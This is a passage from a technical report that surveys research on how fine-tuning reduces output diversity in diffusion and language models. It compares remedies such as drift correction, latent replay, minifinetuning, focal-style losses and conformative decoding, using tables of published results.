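| Photographs | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with drift correction |
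|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 69.9 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Pets | 86.9 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Food | 71.1 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| Flowers | 50.0 | 43.2 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Aircraft | 23.4 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 21.4 |

Fine-tuning on just five photographs of a lamp or a cat made the model worse at recognising food and aircraft. Accuracy on some classes fell by 60 points or more. For example, the model mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves or laptops. The averages are more reliable than these individual results, because picking the worst of about 100 classes exaggerates the damage. Several of the test sets also had only five photographs per class, so each photograph accounted for 20 points of a class's accuracy.

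Other changes affected a picture's appearance but not its subject. Cars changed make, and scenes changed colour. In one experiment, the background colour of the training photographs tinted pictures of unrelated things. The window light in the furniture maker's photographs could likewise spread to pictures without chairs. Concepts close to the training subject changed more than distant ones. After training on one dog, for example, the model drew ordinary dogs of fewer breeds and from fewer viewpoints, even with prior preservation.

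Adding 50 generated images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.2% to 76.1%. Using 2,000 raised it only slightly further, to 77.1%, which was still below the base model's 81.6%.

Laria and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures before and after fine-tuning with three newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 and Sana, and found similar shifts.

### Matching the base model's predictions

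Drift correction makes a small change to prior preservation. It still adds noise to pictures of the class, but trains the network to match the base model's noise prediction instead of the noise itself:

λ‖ε_base(z_pr, c_pr) − ε_tuned(z_pr, c_pr)‖²

The correction's penalty is zero at the start of training, when the fine-tuned and pre-trained models are identical, and grows only as they diverge. The ordinary prior-preservation loss is not zero at the start, so it keeps changing the model, and with only 200 generated pictures the model may begin to overfit to those too. This is probably why the model forgets less with the correction.

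The correction restored most of the lost accuracy. It also protected accuracy on flowers and aircraft, although the pictures it used showed only the class of the trained subject. Matching the base model on pictures of lamps evidently constrains the network well beyond lamps. However, Laria and colleagues gave the correction a weight of 10 and prior preservation a weight of 1, so some of the benefit may come from the larger weight.

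The correction showed little sign of harming specialisation. Similarity to the subject was 0.424 without the correction and 0.428 with it, while agreement with the prompt fell slightly, from 0.790 to 0.780. In a user study, 24 participants judged the corrected model's picture closer to the base model's in 66% of comparisons.

To measure diversity, Laria and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and calculated LPIPS between images with the same prompt. Diversity with the correction was at least as high as with the other methods. The prompts came from the same collection of user prompts as in the first test, so the result concerns variety in general use and does not show that the trained lamp appeared in more rooms or from more angles.

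### Replaying earlier examples

Prior preservation replays images that the base model generated. A developer who adds subjects one at a time can also replay the photographs of earlier subjects, which the base model could not have generated.

The latent replay thesis compared ways of storing examples of earlier concepts. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, called a latent, which takes up about 64 kilobytes instead of 3 megabytes. 30 megabytes of storage could therefore hold either 10 images or 480 latents. During each new stage of training, the stored examples made up half the weight of the loss. The table shows the results for dogs, the first concept, after all five stages, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the average fall in similarity, in percentage points, for all the earlier concepts.

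| Method | Similarity to dog photographs (%) | Diversity | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 63.6 | 1.13 | 16.2 |
| 10 images | 65.6 | 1.17 | 13.6 |
| 480 latents, chosen at random | 77.6 | 1.66 | 4.8 |
| 480 latents, most similar to the new concept | 64.6 | 1.10 | 18.5 |
| All concepts trained together | 84.3 | 1.68 | 0.3 |

Random latent replay preserved the dogs much better and did not hinder the last concept, plushies, whose similarity was 77.7% with replay and 77.0% without it. The advantage probably comes from the number of examples, because the encoder that produces the latents was frozen, so a latent and its image provide almost the same training signal. Each concept had only 8 to 15 photographs, so 480 latents could include every earlier photograph, paired with several different prompts. Average forgetting fell to 7.3 points with 100 stored images, which fits this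 explanation.

Replaying the latents most similar to the new concept was worse than replaying none. When the new concept is a cat, for example, this rule presumably selects the stored pictures most like cats and leaves most of the earlier concept unprotected against forgetting.

The thesis calls its diversity measure the Vendi score but gives a different formula, based on the distances between neighbouring images, so a score of 1.66 does not mean 1.66 kinds of dog. Models that forgot the dogs often generated a later concept instead, so their low scores partly reflect uniform images of the wrong subject and are weaker evidence of how varied their dogs had been.

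### Limits that adapt to overfitting

The method in *APT* limits training on the new subject as well as drift from the base model. It compares the fine-tuned model's loss on the training images with the base model's:

γ = 1 − exp(−T(L_base − L_tuned))

T is the number of denoising steps, usually 1,000, and both losses are running averages. If the fine-tuned model's loss is 0.001 lower, γ is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. The method then shrinks or rotates a training image with probability 0.63, which makes the image's layout harder to memorise, and multiplies the loss by 0.37. It calculates γ separately for ten noise ranges. In the experiments, γ rose faster at low noise, where the model fills in fine detail.

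The indicator counts any improvement over the base model as overfitting, so γ rises whether the furniture maker's model learns the workshop's joints or the window. The method slows learning once the model has changed a lot, but it does not distinguish the changes the maker wants from the others.

Two further penalties keep the fine-tuned model internally close to the base model. One compares the mean and spread of their activations, and the other compares their attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. All the tests, including those of the plain DreamBooth baseline, used SDXL with rank-32 LoRA. Precision and recall were measured against pictures from the unmodified SDXL.

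| Version | Similarity to subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.681 | 0.565 | 0.608 |
| + adaptive training | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.680 |
| + activation penalty | 0.657 | 0.701 | 0.727 |
| + attention penalty (full method) | 0.660 | 0.669 | 0.738 |

The full method covered more of what SDXL generates than plain DreamBooth did, but its pictures looked less like the subject. SDXL scored 0.625 for similarity before fine-tuning, and the score rose by 0.056 with plain DreamBooth and by 0.035 with the full method. By this measure, regularisation reduced specialisation by more than a third. *APT* attributes the lower score to wider scenes, because the similarity measure favours close-ups of the subject.

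Twenty participants chose the full method's pictures 56% of the time, compared with 23% for DreamBooth and 21% for a third method. Their criteria included how closely a picture matched the composition of SDXL's own, which favours a method designed to preserve that composition.

SDXL is also a debatable standard. Given the prompt "a photo of a backpack", it may add a person wearing it, while a model fine-tuned on a backpack draws only the backpack. *APT* counts the missing person as lost knowledge, but someone making a catalogue might prefer the picture without one. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model can also make the subject less accurate. A cute toy captioned as a monster came out too monstrous, because the base model has a strong prior for how monsters look. Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws less well than SDXL, and preserving its prior knowledge sometimes made the pictures worse.

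### General text in a narrow dataset

Researchers can test the effect of adding unrelated data more directly with language models, because general text is easy to obtain. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* added such text to the fine-tuning data to test whether the traces of fine-tuning come from the topic that all the original training documents share.

Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents containing false facts with 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web texts, for three topics and three small models. They measured how much of the topic they could recover from the models' activations and how well the models had learned the false facts.

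Adding 4,000 texts, a ratio of 1:0.1, already weakened the traces substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of a model without the fine-tuning, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the traces weakened more gradually, and learning of the false facts suffered less. At a ratio of 1:2, steering the models with the activation difference produced text barely closer to the false documents than normal, although some tokens related to the topic could still be read from Qwen's activations.

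Using fewer documents with false facts also weakened the traces, but again the models learned the facts less well. It is therefore somewhat unclear how much the mixed models escaped the bias and how much they just learned less, especially in Llama's case. The experiment also measured activations, not the variety of the models' answers, so a model with no detectable trace could still give the same answer every time someone asked it about cake.

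### Softer targets for small text datasets

General text is not always a good substitute for what a model originally learned, particularly if its developer fine-tuned it in several careful stages. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, use the base model's own predictions instead. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give the next token in the example a probability of 1. Minifinetuning trains it towards a compromise:

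target = (1 − a) · base model's probabilities + a · correct token

If the base model's favourite token is wrong, the method chooses a so that the correct token ends up ahead of that favourite by a fixed margin τ. With m for the favourite's probability and p for the correct token's,

a = (m − p + τ)/(1 + m − p)

Suppose the furniture maker fine-tunes a language model on product descriptions in which "finished in" is always followed by "oiled". The base model gives "oiled" a probability of 0.1 and its most likely token, "white", 0.4. With τ = 0.25, a is 0.42, and the targets are 0.48 for "oiled" and 0.23 for "white". All the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. If the base model's most likely token is already correct, the method raises its probability by τ, up to a maximum of 1. Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, while smaller values limit specialisation to preserve more of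 the base model's behaviour.

The exact optimum is therefore no longer a copy of the training data. Whether this helps depends on the target distribution. If the workshop oils every piece of furniture, the right probability for "oiled" is 1, and a model that gives it 0.48 spreads its probability too widely. But keeping some probability on "white" is useful if the dataset missed the painted furniture by chance.

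Belcak and colleagues tested the method on three OpenELM models, with 270 million to 1.1 billion weights, using 4 million tokens each of medical, legal and mathematical text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text. Specialisation is the percentage by which perplexity fell in the new field, and lost generality is the percentage by which it rose on general web text. These are the results for the largest model, with τ = 0.25:

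| Method | Medicine: gain | Medicine: loss | Law: gain | Law: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.3 | 0.7 | 16.9 | 0.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Minifinetuning | 8.2 | 0.2 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| Replay of general text | 8.4 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.1 |

Minifinetuning kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Replay, in which half of each batch was general text, did slightly better on both. However, the replayed text came from the same collection as the general text in the test, an advantage that a developer without the original training data might not have.

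The difference mattered more with less data. With about 500 documents, a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning left the smallest model worse at medical text than it was before fine-tuning. Minifinetuning kept some of the improvement to the end. All these results measure how well the models predict existing text. Belcak and colleagues did not sample new text and measure its diversity.

### Does low rank preserve diversity?

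Many developers expect a small adapter to act as regularisation by itself. Biderman and others (2024) argued that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. The idea, as Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Much is Too Much?*, is that full fine-tuning makes higher-rank changes, which give it more capacity both to specialise and to overwrite old knowledge.

The image results of Laria and colleagues support the claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. LoRA lost less accuracy on all seven sets of photographs they tested, though it still lost several points on most of them. Belcak and colleagues found the opposite. In all nine combinations of model and field, rank-8 LoRA lost more of the model's general performance than full fine-tuning did, and it also learned less. They also tried many ranks of DoRA, a variant of LoRA, on legal text, and every rank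 lost more general performance than minifinetuning did at any setting.

Besides rank, the two studies differ in things such as the kind of model, the amount of data and the choice of checkpoint. For each method, Belcak and colleagues selected the checkpoint that was best at the new field, so LoRA may have trained for longer before reaching it. Their results still show that a low rank does not guarantee less forgetting.

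Rathore and colleagues varied the LoRA rank from 8 to 128 and kept α at twice the rank so that the scale factor stayed the same. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on question-answering datasets. On general knowledge, changing the rank made a difference of less than one percentage point, and every LoRA model beat full fine-tuning. Training Llama on school mathematics lowered its accuracy on that task from 81.7% to between 65.4% and 71.1% with LoRA, and to 56.3% with full fine-tuning. Of the five ranks, the lowest, 8, reduced accuracy the most.

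Training on one subject could also help or harm another. After LoRA training on medical questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 34.3% to 58.2% on legal questions but fell from 31.2% to 21.0% on one set of maths questions. Some of the gains may come from better answer formatting, because an answer counted only if it matched exactly. Qwen scored 11.3% on the medical questions before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably writing many answers in the wrong format.

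Neither language-model study measured diversity, so the direct evidence comes from images, and it mostly doesn't support the idea that training fewer parameters preserves diversity. The plain DreamBooth models in *APT* used rank-32 LoRA, and adding regularisation at the same rank raised their coverage of SDXL's pictures. The rank-1 desk adapter and the GANs also lost diversity, even though very few parameters were trained. The smaller LyCORIS adapters kept more variety at a constant scale factor, but they also fitted the data less closely.

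There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on rank, which is that it limits the directions of an update but not its size. Multiplying B by ten makes the update ten times larger and leaves the rank the same. If every training photograph has the same window, an update along a single direction could add the window to every generated picture. Low rank may slow narrowing when it slows learning, but a lower learning rate or fewer steps can do that too.

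### What each remedy holds fixed

The remedies are designed to keep different things constant, and they require different resources from the developer. The drawbacks below come from different experiments and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Held fixed | Needed | Measured cost to specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preservation | Data: the base model's pictures of the class | 200 to 1,000 generated pictures | Similarity fell from 0.712 to 0.684 |
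| Latent replay | Data: earlier training examples | Storage for them | None for the newest concept |
| Added general text | Data: a broad mix of topics | General text | Weaker learning of the new facts, mainly in Llama |
| Drift correction | Outputs: noise predictions | Generated pictures and the base model | No loss of similarity |
| Minifinetuning | Outputs: next-token probabilities | The base model | Gain on legal text fell from 16.9% to 13.6% |
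| APT | Activations and attention | The base model | Gain in similarity fell by more than a third |
| Low rank | Most directions of weight change | Nothing extra | Gain on legal text fell from 16.9% to 9.8% |

Running the base model alongside the new one takes extra computation but, with an adapter, little extra memory, because the base model is the same network with the adapter switched off. Developers can also combine the methods. When Belcak and colleagues applied minifinetuning to LoRA on the smallest model, the loss of generality on medical text fell from 1.7% to 0.4%, but the gain also fell, from 8.5% to 6.7%.

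If the furniture maker wants velmo chairs and other things in the same picture, training on the base model's pictures of ordinary chairs would help keep "chair" from meaning "velmo chair". Drift correction on those chair pictures might also preserve the model's ability to draw the desk and the orchid, judging by its effect on flowers and aircraft.

To check the fine-tuned model, the maker should compare its pictures of desks and orchids with the base model's pictures from the same prompts and starting noise, and its pictures of velmo chairs with held-out photographs from the workshop.

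## Experiments on language-model training losses

Because cross-entropy rewards copying, researchers have proposed several replacements that should make language models' answers to the same prompt more varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) compares four of them with cross-entropy on six general-purpose models of 8 to 14 billion weights.

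They attribute the loss of variety to ignorance and forgetting. In ignorance, the model learns the dominant patterns in the fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones. In forgetting, it loses alternatives it knew from pre-training. Suppose a tenth of the furniture maker's product descriptions mention ash and none mention walnut. A fine-tuned model that never writes "ash" shows ignorance, and one that can no longer write "walnut" shows forgetting. Ignorance is always a fault relative to the target distribution, but forgetting "walnut" is a fault only if the workshop uses walnut.

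### A rare word under each loss

Suppose a model is given the text "This chair is made of" and assigns "oak" a probability of 0.6, "pine" 0.3 and "ash" 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word, and training changes the scores. The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers the score of "ash", first when the training text continues with "ash" and then when it continues with "oak". GEM and TOFU use β = 0.8, and focal loss and TOFU use γ = 3.

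| Loss | Text says "ash" | Text says "oak" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.900 | −0.100 |
| GEM | +0.930 | −0.070 |
| Focal loss | +1.160 | −0.021 |
| TOFU | +1.199 | −0.015 |

Cross-entropy raises the correct word's score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other word's score by that word's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object that this penalises sensible alternatives too. For example, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like". The updates also don't stop until the alternatives' probabilities reach zero.

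GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation) began as two rules. Training should take probability only from the word the model currently rates most likely, and stop once that word is the correct one. The full version is less strict. It sharpens the model's distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling, which here gives 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. It then lowers each wrong word's score by its sharpened probability, so the score for "ash" falls less when the correct word is "oak".

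Focal loss comes from computer vision. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the correct word's probability, so examples that the model already predicts well count for less. The resulting push is the cross-entropy push multiplied by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

This factor is 1.29 for "ash" (p = 0.1) and 0.21 for "oak" (p = 0.6), so an example with "ash" gets about six times as much weight.

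Klypa and Cherednichenko's method, TOFU (tempered focal loss), multiplies the GEM push by g(p). It calculates g from the probabilities before sharpening, because sharpening makes rare words even less probable and g would then give them too much weight.

### GEM as cross-entropy with a temperature

A temperature divides all the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. GEM's sharpened distribution, s, is therefore the model's distribution at temperature β. The GEM loss for one token is

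−log p(correct) + Σ s(y) log p(y)

where training treats s as a constant. Let q_j be 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The gradient of the first term with respect to token j's score is p_j − q_j, and that of the second is s_j − p_j. They add up to s_j − q_j.

The loss −β log s(correct), which is cross-entropy at temperature β, has exactly the same gradient. Klypa and Cherednichenko therefore conclude that the two kinds of training are equivalent. GEM fits the sharpened distribution to the data, but the model generates without the sharpening, so its outputs are more varied than the fitted distribution.

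At the exact optimum, a GEM model matches a cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1/β, or 1.25 in the example. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real fine-tuning stops well before this optimum, so GEM reaches a different result. But they sampled every model at temperature 1 in their writing tests, so the tests don't show how much of GEM's advantage a user could get by raising the temperature of a cross-entropy model.

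Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, point out that a language model gives every token some probability, including tokens that would be wrong in context. Raising the temperature makes these wrong tokens more likely too. In their analysis, coverage of the target distribution typically rises with temperature at first, then falls as errors accumulate. They recommend training for wide coverage and then lowering the temperature to improve quality.

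The exact optima also show how these losses relate to the target distribution. Suppose 90% of the workshop's chairs are oak and 10% are ash, the descriptions have the same proportions, and training continues until the average push is zero.

| Loss | Oak | Ash | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| GEM | 85% | 15% | 0.91 |
| Focal loss | 65% | 35% | 0.66 |
| TOFU | 64% | 36% | 0.66 |

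The last three models are over-dispersed, since they mention ash more often than the workshop uses it. Over-dispersion could offset a collapse caused by limited data, but it would be an error in a model that already fits the target.

Klypa and Cherednichenko cite the success of GEM as evidence for forgetting and the success of focal loss as evidence for ignorance. But both losses would make outputs more varied even in a model that had neither forgotten nor ignored anything, which weakens the case for the two proposed causes.

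### Results after training on Alpaca

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions and responses generated by a language model. They trained each model for one pass through the data, using rank-16 LoRA on a compressed copy of the base model. Three of the six models had only been pre-trained, so earlier fine-tuning could not have affected their results.

The main tests were Short Stories, in which the model finishes 100 stories from their first four sentences, and Small Prompts, a set of 129 short questions and requests. The models wrote ten responses of up to 64 tokens to each prompt. A larger language model rated the responses' coherence, consistency and fluency from 0 to 5. These are the results for OLMo-2-13B, one of the three models with no earlier fine-tuning. Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so a higher score means less diversity.

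| Training | Small Prompts: Self-BLEU | Small Prompts: quality | Short Stories: Self-BLEU | Short Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.9 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 45.0 | 4.3 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

On Small Prompts, fine-tuning with cross-entropy more than tripled the overlap between responses and raised their quality by 0.5 points. With TOFU, overlap increased only about a quarter as much, but quality rose by only 0.3 points. Across six models and two sets of prompts, cross-entropy reduced diversity in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on Short Stories, where the base version kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of finishing the story, a result of its earlier training.

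Base models often give irrelevant answers, so some of the lost variety was probably worthless. When Klypa and Cherednichenko asked a cross-entropy model for a funny joke ten times, four of the answers were a joke about a chicken at a séance and three were a joke about scientists and atoms. The TOFU model's answers were less repetitive, but some of its extra variety was worthless too. For example, one of its jokes was that firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

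NoveltyBench, which counts functionally different answers, gives better evidence that the gain is not just in wording. Out of ten answers from OLMo-2-13B, an average of 6.5 were distinct after cross-entropy training and 8.3 after TOFU. The losses ranked in roughly the same order on texts of up to 512 tokens and after training on UltraFeedback, another instruction dataset. After training on UltraFeedback with TOFU, however, OLMo-2-13B scored 3.5 for quality on Small Prompts, below the base model's 3.8.

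### The cost of λ-PR

λ-PR, the loss from Verine and colleagues, excludes tokens that the model already predicts confidently and gives less weight to very improbable ones. It produced by far the least overlap, but its quality scores were well below the base model's. With λ-PR, OLMo-2-13B also answered only 39.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 58.9% after cross-entropy training. Its low Self-BLEU therefore probably reflects a good deal of incoherent text.

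The comparison may be unfair to λ-PR, since Verine and colleagues intended users to lower the temperature after such training. The model in the comparison had wide coverage, but its temperature was still 1.

### Mathematics and factual knowledge

In mathematics, varied attempts are useful if at least one reaches a correct solution. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models on 100,000 worked problems and let them try each test problem 16 times. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of a set of school problems at least once with TOFU, compared with 81.7% with cross-entropy. However, only 46.8% of its attempts were correct with TOFU, against 60.1% with cross-entropy, so the gain is useful only to someone who can check several answers and pick out a correct one. The temperature was 0.3 for TOFU and 1 for cross-entropy, so the difference does not come from the loss alone.

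The evidence on forgetting is less clear. Li and colleagues reported that GEM reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by 83% compared with cross-entropy, but in the Alpaca experiments factual accuracy was about the same with both losses. OLMo-2-13B scored 58.9% on MMLU with cross-entropy and 58.6% with GEM. If forgetting explains the narrower answers, it must affect the model's alternative ways of responding much more than its factual knowledge.

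All of this evidence applies to narrow datasets only by inference. Alpaca is large and covers many kinds of task, and the models saw each example once, whereas someone fine-tuning on 200 product descriptions would probably repeat them many times. Klypa and Cherednichenko also compared the fine-tuned models' diversity with the base model's and between losses, but not with that of the language model that wrote the training responses. If that model tended to produce the same few jokes, a fine-tuned model that repeats them may be matching its source.

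### Less repetition within one text

A result from much smaller datasets seems to contradict these findings. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on only 2,000 text sequences, going through them 20 times until the training loss was close to zero. The models wrote better continuations of new texts, although by the theory of exact optima they should have learned only to copy their training data.

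Carlsson and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and often makes base models repeat the same sentence. They measured diversity by the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in a passage divided by its length. In the last 96 tokens of longer continuations, fine-tuning raised this ratio from 34.5% to 62.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73.8% for the original human texts. People judged the fine-tuned model's continuation at least as good as the human one 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6% before fine-tuning.

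This measures variety within one text. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so there is no variety between answers to measure. The study also calculated Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between texts, but it compared continuations of different openings. Overlap fell for two of the three models tested and hardly changed for Llama, from 0.9 to 1.0. Hyperfitting therefore did not make texts on different subjects more alike, but these results do not show how varied ten sampled answers to one prompt would be.

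Those ten answers would probably be more alike. Llama's average probability for its most likely token rose from 48.4% to 74.4%, and Carlsson and colleagues warn that sampling from such a model at its normal temperature may give nearly the same text each time. A hyperfitted model could write a product description that never repeats a phrase but produce almost the same one for the next request.

Copying was rare, with fewer than 2% of the generated texts sharing more than ten consecutive tokens with the training data, although the longest match was 40 tokens. Training on the same 2,000 sequences in a different order changed a model's favourite token about 30% of the time. Such variation between runs can by itself narrow each model's outputs.

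*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined why the loops disappear. Lowering the temperature cannot remove them, because it makes the top-ranked token more probable without changing which token ranks first. Hyperfitting changes the ranking of tokens. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), the hyperfitted version's choice differed from the original's first choice at 43% of steps, and about 13% of its chosen tokens had originally ranked below tenth.

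The distribution narrowed at the same time. TinyLlama's average entropy fell from 2.08 to 0.86, roughly the difference between choosing among eight equally likely tokens and choosing among two or three. Its share of repeated word pairs fell from 59% to 14%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning reduced repeated pairs only from 66% to 65%, while LoRA reduced them to 25%.

### Using the base model during decoding

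Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, left training unchanged and used the base model to restore variety as the fine-tuned model writes. Their method, conformative decoding, first keeps only the fine-tuned model's most probable tokens, up to a total probability of at least 95%. It then scores each remaining token as

γ log p_tuned + (1 − γ) log p_base

and converts the scores back into probabilities. This is a geometric mixture of the two models, restricted to tokens that the fine-tuned model finds plausible. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "oak" 0.9 and "ash" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.5 each. With γ = 0.5, the result is 0.75 and 0.25. If the fine-tuned model gave "oak" 0.96, the first step would discard "ash" and the base model could not bring it back.

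Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on five models of 7 to 9 billion weights, generating 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. Variety within a prompt rose modestly but significantly for four models, and quality did not decline. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and by one measure its stories became less varied. It had lost the least variety during fine-tuning, so it may have had less to regain.

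Applying the mixture before discarding tokens gave more variety but often poor text. The paper states that a higher γ increases diversity, but in its formula a higher γ gives more weight to the fine-tuned model. This discrepancy doesn't affect the experiments, which used only γ = 0.5.

These models were trained on human preferences as well as example responses. In the two models whose training stages could be compared, preference training had reduced variety more than training on example responses had. The test therefore does not show how much variety conformative decoding would restore after supervised fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

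### Fine-tuning on software architecture

Vo, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture*, used a much narrower dataset of 95 architecture decision records, short documents in which software architects describe a design problem and explain their choice. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion weights for ten passes over 76 of the records, using LoRA and the ordinary loss.

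For each of the other 19 problems, the models wrote three solutions. Diversity was the average distance between the solutions' embeddings. Another language model rated from 0 to 100 how well each solution agreed with the architect's decision and with good practice.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.283 | 0.429 | 71.7 | 56.1 |
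| Mistral-7B | 0.280 | 0.377 | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.274 | 0.355 | 62.4 | 57.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.541 | 0.437 | 51.1 | 50.8 |

Diversity rose in eight of the ten models, so fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset does not always narrow the output. But ratings fell in nine, which suggests that much of the new variety was worse solutions. For some models, putting two examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. With this method, OLMo-2-7B's rating rose to 73.6 and its diversity was 0.252.

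The range of the models' diversity scores also narrowed, from 0.27–0.54 to 0.36–0.52. This resembles the survey and programming experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, in which models moved closer to the diversity of the human data, some from above and others from below. With only three solutions per problem, some of this narrowing could be due to chance, because unusually high or low scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Each record contains only one architect's decision. Having several architects solve the same 19 problems would show how varied good solutions are, and whether the fine-tuned models moved towards that level or past it.

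## Comparisons of released models

Few research groups can afford to fine-tune a language model on two million examples, but anyone can download one that a developer has already trained. If the developer also releases checkpoints from between training stages, researchers can see at which stage the outputs became more alike.

The drawback is that developers change many things at once. Suppose two furniture makers publish adapters, and the first maker's adapter draws more varied chairs. That maker may have used more varied photographs, a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. Someone who has only the finished adapters can't tell which of these differences mattered, whereas an experimenter could change one and keep the rest the same. Developers also tend to release the version that did best in their own tests, so a released model is not a typical result of its training recipe.

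### Three lines of Olmo 3

The most detailed comparison uses Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of 7 billion weights each: one base model and 12 models that the developers trained from it in three lines.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning and answers, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through preference training, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, followed by reinforcement learning. Of these three stages, the six RL-Zero models had only reinforcement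 learning.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 outputs, removed any written reasoning and scored the rest on four measures of diversity: variety of wording, mean distance between sentence embeddings, the Vendi score, and how much the outputs contradict one another. The main results use the mean embedding distance, which they call semantic diversity. The Vendi score gave similar results, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses the same embeddings.

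The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity was left after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line, while the Instruct line was 38% below the base model at the same stage. The paper's text says Think lost more on every task, but its tables show this for only 13 of the 15. Preference training then removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, and both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that preference training removed little from Think because little was left. But the preference data also differed, as Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by another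 language model.

The base model's 16 outputs had an average Vendi score of about 3.4, compared with about 1.8 for those of the final Think and Instruct models. The lower scores reflect less variety in meaning. Wording often became more varied, most clearly in stories, where Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Embedding-based measures can also miss disagreement. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or inconsistency.

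The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them improved much less than Think. They answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. These results are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model much better without reducing its diversity.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

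Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all outputs and once across only the correct ones.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs. On HumanEval, for example, diversity fell by 0.032 among correct programs and by 0.318 among all programs, so narrowing among correct programs accounts for about 10% of the total.

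| Task | All outputs: base | All outputs: Instruct | Correct only: base | Correct only: Instruct | Share from correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
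| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
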